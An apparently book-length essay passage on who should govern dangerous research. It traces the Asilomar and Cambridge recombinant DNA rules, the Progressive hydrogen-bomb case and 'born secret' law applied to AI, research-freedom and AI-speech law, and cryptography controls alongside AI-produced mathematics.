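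The participants defined four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work required little more than wearing laboratory coats, not eating or smoking, and disinfecting promptly. High-risk work required airlocks, negative air pressure, showers on leaving, and treatment of all waste. The participants also relied on biological barriers: bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Cloning DNA from warm-blooded animals required both a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria, because such DNA might contain unknown viruses. A low-risk laboratory and the safest available bacteria were enough for most DNA from cold-blooded animals.

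Three kinds of experiment remained temporarily forbidden: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. For everything else, the participants had replaced the ban with conditions. This made compliance easier, because a scientist who disliked the conditions could still do the experiment by building a laboratory that met them.

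The NIH turned these proposals into guidelines, which it released in June 1976. The guidelines assigned each experiment a level of physical containment from P1 to P4 and a level of biological containment from EK1 to EK3. EK2, for example, required strains of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators also proposed several laws during the 1970s, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed one in 1977. According to the National Library of Medicine, no federal or state proposal became law, though it wrongly says the same of local proposals.

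### Cambridge calls its own halt

Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA in Cambridge, and a local newspaper's exposé helped turn an academic dispute into a public one. The city council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

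The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. In the City of Cambridge's letter of 6 August 1976, he explained why he had rejected two ways of forming the board. If he appointed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the rest. If he appointed scientists, he would struggle to find any without a settled view, since the dispute had begun among scientists. So he chose eight residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor.

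None of the board's members had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to extend the moratorium by 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30, as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. The council passed the ordinance 9–0 on 7 February 1977, with Vellucci voting for it although he had fought for a ban, The Harvard Crimson reported.

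The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. Laboratories had to use EK2 bacteria in all P3 experiments, test the resulting organisms for antibiotic resistance, and try to check whether workers were carrying the bacteria in their guts. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory. The ordinance banned experiments that the NIH rated as more hazardous than P3 with EK2.

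### How the rules loosened

The NIH guidelines could be amended, and within a few years experience with engineered genes had shown that the dangers were minimal, according to the National Library of Medicine. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 paper on AI and genomics, gives a less flattering account, in which scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade as competitive pressure mounted. Both accounts can be true, because researchers who want fewer rules will look hard for evidence that the rules are unnecessary, and sometimes they will be right. Since the evidence was reassuring, this case cannot show whether scientists would have kept the restrictions despite competition if they had found a serious hazard.

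Cambridge relaxed its rules less readily. Even if the NIH lowered the containment required for an experiment, the ordinance required researchers to get approval from a city committee. In 1981 the council extended its regulations, and councillor Sandra Graham said that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves", The Harvard Crimson reported. Academics resented oversight by city officials without technical knowledge, but by then biotechnology companies and their investors wanted predictable rules, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*. Local laws in the Boston area therefore multiplied even as fear of the research faded.

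### Scientists, states and the public

Scientists have a good claim to decide because they understand the work. Nobody on a city council could have written the Berg letter, because it required knowing which combinations of resistance genes already existed in nature. Scientists also noticed the danger first and acted without waiting for a law. And their professional networks cross borders. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

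The scientists at Asilomar knew much more about building the molecules than about what would happen if they escaped. They admitted that little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survived outside, and that molecular biologists did not usually study such questions. According to Matthew Cobb, a historian of genetic engineering, in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter but by then thought there was no danger, heckled that "we can't even measure the fucking risks!" Cobb thinks the participants accepted rules partly because they feared that federal regulation would be harsher.

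They also had careers and, in some cases, money at stake. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to find that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key genetic engineering technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, the whole effort would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether self-interest had shaped the scientists' judgement of the risks. A conflict of interest does not make a judgement wrong, though, and the risks did turn out to be small.

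The same people also set the meeting's agenda. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, who study the politics of science, point out in *CRISPR Democracy* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that the organisers kept biosecurity and ethics off it. Americans dominated the meeting, a few Europeans came, and nobody represented the developing world. The participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy, and "making it in private". Jasanoff and her co-authors see the long fight over genetically modified crops as the public reopening the questions that Asilomar had closed.

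This criticism is persuasive about who should have taken part, but less so about what a wider meeting would have achieved. The crop dispute involved trade, patents and distrust of Monsanto, so a longer agenda in 1975 might not have prevented it. A session on weapons might not have exposed the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons programme either, since members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it. The narrow agenda also helped the participants reach agreement in four days.

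States can claim a mandate from voters and the power to enforce what they decide. Weinstein (2009), in *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science*, argues that the representative branches of government, not the courts, should set limits on research when those limits mainly concern general welfare rather than individual rights. State power also reaches people who feel no loyalty to the profession. The NIH could withdraw grants, but this gave it no power over a company without one. Cambridge could fine such a company or close its laboratory.

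That power stopped at the city boundary, so a researcher could do a forbidden experiment in a town without an ordinance. Treaties extend a veto further but depend on the states that sign them to comply. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after scientists met at Asilomar. The Soviet Union broke the treaty, while the scientists' pause apparently held without any legal force, though the scientists were giving up only a few months of experiments rather than a weapon. Governments may also restrict research or cut its funding for reasons that have little to do with its risks, and Cobb found many participants at the 2025 anniversary meeting in denial about the Trump administration's attacks on science and its funding.

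The public has a claim to a say because an escaped organism could infect people who had not agreed to the experiment. The Cambridge board is good evidence against the usual objection that laypeople can't follow the science. Its members learned enough to agree with most experts on the main question and still add safeguards of their own. But they depended on what the experts told them, and a lay board can be swayed by whoever presents better. Cambridge Day suggests that supporters of the research had the more polished argument as well as the better data.

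Consultation is also slow. The board needed roughly 35 meetings to consider one kind of research at two universities. Its eight members could also speak only for Cambridge, although a dangerous microbe would have spread beyond the city. At that pace, no citizens' board could review the thousands of research ideas that AI systems can generate. A board could set rules for whole classes of work, as the Cambridge board more or less did, but someone else would then have to decide which class each project belonged to.

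The political theorist Mark Brown, who has developed his argument with David Guston, asks what scientists can claim against any of these authorities. In *Cosa significa avere un diritto alla ricerca?*, he distinguishes two ideas of a right to research. The more common one protects an individual from interference by government and society. Brown prefers to treat the right as a claim to civic membership, so that every citizen has a general right to inquire because democracies need free inquiry. Scientific research is only one form of inquiry, and the general right does not protect all of it. Even where the right applies, it does not show that a project is worth doing, so scientists still have to make their case in public.

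On Brown's view, the Cambridge council violated no one's rights by pausing the experiments, but it owed the researchers a hearing and reasons, and it provided both. A weakness of his argument is that if research earns protection through public deliberation, research on subjects the majority dislikes will get the least, even though it may need protection most. The general right to inquire protects people who read, think and argue about an unpopular question, but not necessarily those who need a laboratory to answer it.

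### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers invited many of the groups missing from the 1975 meeting there, including social scientists, activists, Indigenous organisations and Chinese researchers. During the meeting, civil society groups still issued an open statement disputing its democratic legitimacy, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

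The participants reached no common conclusion about self-governance. They published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10% of attendees, or about 30 people. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) uses the philosophy of language to contrast these with the original meeting. The scientists made a promise in 1975 that the NIH could turn into rules, but the 2025 entreaties were requests to other people, so no regulator had a promise to enforce. The contrast is slightly overstated, because the 1975 summary also only urged scientists to use its proposals as a guide. The clearest promise came in 1974, when the signatories of the Berg letter said they would stop too.

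Cobb is more forgiving of the entreaties and sees them as beginnings. The 1975 meeting had one limited aim that a vote could settle, while the later one covered pathogens, AI, synthetic cells, environmental release and the economics of biotechnology, though it left out gain-of-function research and the genetic modification of human embryos. The later meeting was more representative but produced no commitment comparable to the first's. We can't conclude from two meetings that wider participation makes agreement impossible, particularly since the second also had a much wider agenda.

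The most detailed entreaty concerned AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, Bromberg and colleagues expect AI to greatly accelerate biological discovery, but also to raise the risk of accidents and help people develop weapons. They discuss tiered access to AI systems, audits, and screening of orders for synthetic biological molecules, and concede that many such safeguards do not exist yet or lack adequate testing. One proposal adapts the Asilomar scheme directly by giving AI models "data access levels" based on the biosafety levels of laboratories. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, its proponents accept that the levels would not be enough alone. Participants had a recent example of why in Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect people,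 but within a month of publication a user had put such data back and posted the altered model online.

### Self-governance without a profession

The Berg letter worked because its signers were the people who would otherwise have done the experiments. An AI system cannot make that kind of promise, because it belongs to no profession, has no grant to lose and will not face its critics at a conference. *Scientific slop* makes a related point about publishing, where the existing safeguards were designed for scientific texts written slowly and at some expense by trained people with reputations at stake.

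The responsibility therefore falls on the people around the system. Professional norms can bind a biologist who directs an AI agent, as they bound Berg, but they don't bind a user with no scientific training or career. The developer can make a promise on behalf of its system and build in a refusal that restrains everyone who uses it through the company's own service. Berg had less power, since he could only ask for restraint. The developer's self-governance is also of a different kind, because the company mostly restrains its customers and has a financial interest in how much it restrains them.

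If a company's own AI agents do the research, the company is investigator, employer and judge of the risk. The scientists at Asilomar expected the head of each laboratory to explain the hazards to staff before work began. A company using agents may have few staff to inform, and few who could object. If the universities' secret patent application had become known, it could have discredited the Asilomar meeting by making the scientists' restraint look self-serving. An AI company that sells research always has a conflict of interest, because it makes money from the work whose risks it judges.

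Cambridge regulated private research by making the professional guidelines law and giving a city committee the right to visit laboratories. Some biotechnology companies welcomed such rules, which suggests that firms don't always resist outside control, at least when it makes their business more predictable. However, the city could inspect a recombinant DNA laboratory because it was a building in Cambridge. If an AI agent does the work in silico, the company, the computers and the user may be in different countries, and there may be no laboratory to inspect.

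## The Progressive case and the legal protection of inquiry

In 1979 the United States government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, from printing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced it together without a laboratory. He had no security clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents, but the government argued that his explanation was still secret.

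### The article and the injunction

Morland had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he read public sources, toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission and interviewed employees, usually telling them why he was asking. He and his editors hoped that explaining the bomb would encourage people to argue about nuclear policy.

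George Rathjens, a professor of political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded. When he received a draft of the article, he urged the magazine not to publish it and then sent the draft to the department. The editors also submitted the article and asked officials to check its accuracy. The officials replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

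In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction to block publication until the case was decided. American courts presume that such prior restraints are unconstitutional. Warren relied on a narrow exception from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court remarked that a government at war could stop people from publishing the sailing dates of troop transports. He thought the technical details of a hydrogen bomb were the modern equivalent.

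His main argument compared two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This is an expected-value argument that leaves out the probability of annihilation, which was low by his own findings. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of gifted scientists. He found only that the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. If judges may weigh annihilation without asking how likely it is, they can suppress almost anything about weapons.

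Warren had better grounds for thinking the article revealed something new. The Nobel laureate Hans Bethe swore that its concepts did not appear in the public literature. Theodore Postol, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive its contents from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, but Warren believed Bethe. Warren also wrote that even where the facts were public, the author had needed enough expertise to pick out the relevant ones. "The right questions had to be asked," he said, "or the correct educated guesses had to be made."

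The secrecy also made the case hard to contest. Morland and his editors declined security clearances because accepting them would have meant giving up their freedom to publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and saw the secret evidence, but could not discuss it with their clients. Even in court, it was impossible to fully meet Heather Douglas's conditions for a fair ban, that it be explicit and open to debate.

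### How the secret got out

The injunction lasted about six months, and the lawsuit itself revealed information. Warren found that public sources suggested several possible designs but none correctly described the type in American weapons. By suing, the government tacitly confirmed that Morland's version was substantially right, as a group of Argonne scientists complained to Senator John Glenn. Bostrom would later call this kind of disclosure an attention hazard.

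Meanwhile, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren ruled that the mistake did not put them in the public domain. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator describing what he had worked out from public sources, and sent copies to several newspapers. The department classified the letter and obtained an order against one student newspaper, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September.

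The government then dropped its case as moot. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine published the article in November. Warren's opinion was a trial judge's preliminary ruling that no higher court reviewed, and it does not bind other judges. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, therefore overstates its authority in writing that it still provides precedent for decisions about classified information.

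The injunction failed because it covered only one magazine, and other people could reach or print similar conclusions. It did delay publication by six months, and Warren had argued that delay matters with weapons of mass destruction. But nobody has shown that the delay slowed a foreign weapons programme, and no public evidence links the published article to any country's bomb.

### Secret from the moment it exists

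Most government information is open until an official classifies it, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the start. It kept a category called Restricted Data from a 1946 act. The government's online eCFR defines this category as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

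The definition does not depend on who produced the data or how. During the case, the lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that the government therefore did not have to show a leak, or even that anyone had already classified the information. The Princeton University researchers Zhang and Henderson add in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule covers independent discoveries. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. In the 1960s the government had asked two scientists to try to design a bomb, and gave them security clearances because anything they came up with would be secret.

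The reasoning behind the rule is that a working design is equally dangerous whoever finds it, and that information might spread if it is left unprotected until an official reviews it. But researchers can break the law without realising it. In the programme's early years, scientists complained of an "intolerable fear" that publishing any finding might violate the Act.

The Act has limits, though. The offence Warren considered is communicating Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to harm the United States or to help a foreign nation gain an advantage. It does not cover working something out and keeping it to oneself. The government also made an exception for research into new methods of separating isotopes, which worried both Sinsheimer and Bostrom. Under notices published in 1967 and 1972, most of this work could stay unclassified until it showed a "reasonable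 potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material.

The statutory definition of Restricted Data applies to a private researcher's work from the start, but the Department of Energy formally treats the work as Restricted Data only after deciding to classify it. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*, current in January 2025, requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to make that decision in writing, and neither can delegate it. The department must announce the decision publicly, though without giving details. The matching rule in the eCFR refers to information generated by "persons in the United States".

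### A bomb design derived by an AI system

A bomb design produced by an AI system would fit the definition of Restricted Data, just as Morland's did. But the Act imposes its duties on persons, and the regulations define a person as an individual, a company, an institution or a similar entity. Software would be hard to fit within that definition, so the government would have to pursue the developer or the user.

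Zhang and Henderson think a developer would probably be liable if its model gave out such a design, even one assembled from public sources. They note that Warren more or less took the editors' "reason to believe" for granted once he had found the information harmful, and suggest that a court might treat a developer the same way, especially one that had publicly warned of nuclear risks. But Warren also found that officials had told the editors before the lawsuit that publication would injure the United States. A developer has had no such warning about an answer it has never seen. Treating general safety warnings as proof of knowledge would also penalise developers for looking for dangers.

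Timing is a bigger problem. Morland finished his article, the government read it, and a judge had time to intervene before it was printed. A chatbot that works out a design for a user discloses it in the same step. A signature from the Secretary of Energy would come too late, and an injunction against one answer would leave the model able to produce another.

The restriction would therefore have to apply to the model. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a company runs the model on its own computers and can filter its outputs, perhaps only the dangerous outputs are secret. But if the company releases an open-weight model from which anyone can extract the design, they suggest the parameters themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training encoded the information. Under that theory, thousands of people could download a nuclear secret without knowing it. No court has adopted the theory,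 and enforcing it after a release would be nearly impossible.

Warren treated a compilation of public facts as a new secret because few people had the skill to compile them. AI also weakens that reasoning. If many people can get an AI system to do this, suppressing one article achieves less, while restricting the system becomes more tempting. Zhang and Henderson ask whether governments should concentrate on later stages instead. Nuclear weapons are a good candidate for that approach because, as Warren put it, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." A design is useless without nuclear material and an industry to process it.

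So far the government has mostly worked with developers rather than suing them. From April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The agency and Anthropic later developed an automatic classifier for nuclear conversations. They tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts and reported that it was 96% accurate (FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*).

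A classifier with that accuracy would still flag many innocent conversations. Suppose one nuclear conversation in a thousand is dangerous and the classifier misclassifies 4% of each kind. It would flag about 40 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. A company might accept that if a flag only prompts a closer look, but if a flag ends the conversation, nearly everyone it stops will be a student or a curious reader.

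### Freedom of research in treaties and constitutions

Laws protecting research are usually short, and how much they protect depends on their exceptions. The broadest of these laws is Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), in which states "undertake to respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". Article 4 allows limits only if they are set by law, are compatible with the nature of the right and serve solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it.

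In 2020 the United Nations committee that monitors the Covenant explained the article in General Comment 25, which is authoritative guidance but not binding law. The committee lists researchers' freedom to choose their aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad, and withdraw from projects on grounds of conscience. States that limit the content of research bear a "strict burden of justification". But the committee also endorses precaution when an activity might cause unacceptable harm and the science is uncertain, so both sides of a dispute over dangerous research can cite the comment. The committee also treats ordinary people as participants in science, which would help an amateur using an AI system more than a right reserved for professionals.

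Article 13 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union provides that "The arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom shall be respected. Article 52 permits limits on these freedoms if they are set by law, preserve the essence of the right and are proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, but the EU's Court of Justice has enforced Article 13 within that scope. In 2020 it ruled that Hungary had breached the article with the conditions it imposed on foreign universities, which had driven the Central European University to move most of its teaching to Vienna.

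Germany's constitution offers stronger protection. Under Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, "Arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free", and unlike the guarantee of free expression in the same article, this provision has no clause allowing ordinary laws to restrict it. A restriction must therefore protect something else of constitutional rank, such as life, health or human dignity. In a leading 1973 judgment on university governance in Lower Saxony, the Federal Constitutional Court defined scientific activity as any serious, planned attempt to discover the truth. The state may not decide that research is unscientific because it dislikes the conclusion.

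The same court has allowed lawmakers to limit this protection as a precaution. In 2010 it upheld restrictions in Germany's Genetic Engineering Act, including a public register of sites growing modified plants and rules making growers liable to their neighbours. It accepted that the rules interfered with research, but held that legislators could act before scientists had established the long-term effects. German law therefore requires a weighty reason for a veto, but not proof that the harm will happen.

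European politicians have tried to turn the general principle into detailed law. In January 2024 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on the freedom of scientific research. In May 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to write that freedom into law through a European Research Area Act, which the Commission planned to propose in 2026. Both initiatives responded mainly to political pressure on universities and researchers. A law designed for that problem might protect professors from government interference but do little to protect research by a company's AI agents. It could also leave existing controls on dangerous research in place, such as the export licence that the Dutch government required before a virologist could publish his work on flu.

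### Publication and experiment in American law

The US Constitution does not mention research. American scientists rely mostly on the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". The amendment strongly protects scientists who want to publish, as the presumption against prior restraint shows, but the Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to experiment.

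Courts usually treat an experiment as conduct. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning a draft card, the government may restrict conduct that also expresses something if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more than necessary. Containment rules like those in Cambridge easily pass this test because they aim to keep microbes in the laboratory and leave scientists free to say what they like. Rules requiring consent from human subjects also pass. A law that forbade experiments because legislators feared what people would learn from them would be more vulnerable to challenge.

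Research done on a computer is harder to classify, because running a simulation is an action but produces only information. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which concerned the sale of prescription records, the Supreme Court said that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Courts had already treated computer source code as speech in a dispute over encryption. Taken literally, those rulings would protect many computations better than the equivalent laboratory experiments. The government could then more easily defend a general limit on computing power than a ban on computing the answers to particular questions, although the ban would interfere with far less research.

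### Whether research by an AI is protected

People can argue that the law protects an AI system's work without showing that the system has rights of its own, because the user can claim the protection instead and is the most obvious claimant. EFF, an American digital rights group, argued in 2025 that a chatbot's output often reflects the user's instructions and so expresses something human. This argument is convincing when a researcher chooses the question, directs the analysis and uses the result, but weaker when someone tells an agent to find something interesting and leaves it to work unsupervised.

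*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, relies on the rights of two other claimants, readers and developers. It argues that readers have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and guardrails. The second argument draws on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media moderation. But if editorial control protects a developer's answers, it also protects the developer's refusals. Because the First Amendment restrains governments rather than private companies, it would not help a user whom the developer turns away.

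The better precedent concerns the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American recipients and did not need to decide what rights the foreign senders had. The same argument could apply when the sender is an AI system. The right has limits. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist even though American professors wanted to hear him in person.

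Federal judge Anne Conway considered these arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleged that a chatbot had led her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In May 2025 she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The title overstates the ruling, because she left the question open. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called her decision a "punt". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from a conservative think tank, criticised her for doubting that words exchanged with a user are speech.

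The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. FIRE, a free-speech group, had warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without constitutional protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. That is somewhat exaggerated, since a ban would still have to satisfy other laws and survive politically. But the brief identifies the right issue for research, because if an AI system's answers are merely a product, a government could ban a subject from them as it might ban lead from toys.

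The August 2026 ruling in *Meta v. Bonta* suggests another way to divide the rights. Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law restricting addictive social media feeds for minors. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* reports that he compared personalised feeds to a mirror showing users their own interests, and did not treat them as the platforms' speech. Applying the same reasoning to chatbots would weaken the developer's claim and arguably strengthen the user's. The comparison is imperfect because a feed selects posts people have already written, while an AI scientist may produce a claim nobody has made before.

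Lawsuits may do more than legislation to decide which subjects AI can discuss. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. FIRE's preferred precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which the court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable after two people who relied on it fell ill and needed liver transplants. FIRE fears that broad liability will lead developers to stop their models from discussing useful but risky subjects, even though no legislature voted to restrict them. However, unlike an encyclopedia, which gives every reader the same text, a chatbot writes its answer for one person, who may have just said what they plan to do with it. In October 2026, a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband told a federal court that the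 First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Research that an AI agent starts by itself has the weakest protection while it is under way, because no user may have asked the question and no reader may be waiting for the answer. The company running the agent could still challenge a ban. In Germany, companies can claim constitutional rights where the nature of the right allows, and an organised research programme run by machines might count as a serious, planned attempt to discover the truth. An American company would have to persuade a court that the computation itself was speech. The claim would be much stronger once a person wanted to read or publish the results, so a government that feared the answer would have good reason to act before then.

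## Cryptography, a field that needs no laboratory

American courts came to treat source code as speech because of a dispute over cryptography, the study of codes that keep messages secret. Cryptanalysis is the study of breaking those codes. Both are mathematics, so a researcher needs little more than paper and a computer. Until the 1970s, government agencies did most of the serious work, above all the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Then academics took up the subject, and the government spent more than twenty years trying to restrain them.

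### From a warning letter to *Bernstein*

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might be breaking arms export law. The export rules classed cryptographic equipment and technical data about it as munitions, and giving a talk that foreigners attended could count as exporting technical data.

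The letter had small effects. Hellman presented his students' papers himself at a conference that October, because Stanford's lawyers thought a tenured professor would be easier to defend. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman put off mailing their paper on the RSA cipher to the thousands of people who had asked for it, then sent it out in December. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas was unconstitutional.

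Secrecy orders had more legal force. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid applicants to disclose an invention if a defence agency objects, and anyone who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. In 1978 the office issued orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Both complained publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months. The Act also had a gap, because researchers who published without seeking a patent never came to the office's attention.

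The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some cryptographers submitted papers, but the scheme did not require anyone to.

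The export rules lasted longest. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms dealer's licence. He sued in 1995. By then the rules were hard to defend because officials had let an author's book of cipher code leave the country but refused permission for the same code on a disk. A trial judge ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, two to one, that licensing source code in this way was an unconstitutional prior restraint. *Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests because the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before any rehearing.

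Commerce probably did as much as the courts to open the field. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were selling it. The government was better at restraining products than research. For much of the 1990s, American companies sold deliberately weakened software abroad, while the mathematics behind the strong versions was available in any good university library.

### Why secrets in mathematics get out

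The recombinant DNA rules controlled research through grants, laboratories and organisms. A cryptographer has no dangerous material to lock up and no site for an inspector to visit, and anyone can copy the work in seconds. A censor also has to worry that people who have never seen the work could discover the same results independently.

Public-key cryptography is the standard example. It lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, while only the holder of the matching private key can read it. James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised by 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found essentially the same method in 1977 without knowing of Cocks's work. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, though by then the secrecy had been of little use for twenty years.

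Rediscovery can take much longer. The IBM team that designed a national encryption standard in 1974 knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics rediscovered and published it around 1990. Historical examples also exaggerate how reliably secrets fail, because findings that nobody has rediscovered may still be secret. Independent rediscovery is therefore a strong argument against relying on permanent secrecy, but a weaker one against delay.

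AI may make the delay very short. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are to solve. Hours later Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof. Both companies dated their proofs to 16 October, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. If one company had suppressed its proof, the other would still have had one. Russell Impagliazzo, who had helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, was shocked that it all happened on one day. The companies reported the dates themselves, and the coincidence is less surprising if both were giving similar systems the same famous problems, though that is also a reason to expect more such coincidences.

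### The 722 manuscripts

Three weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings.

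About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A Lean check shows that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the manuscript claims. For the other results, readers had only the written argument, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors.

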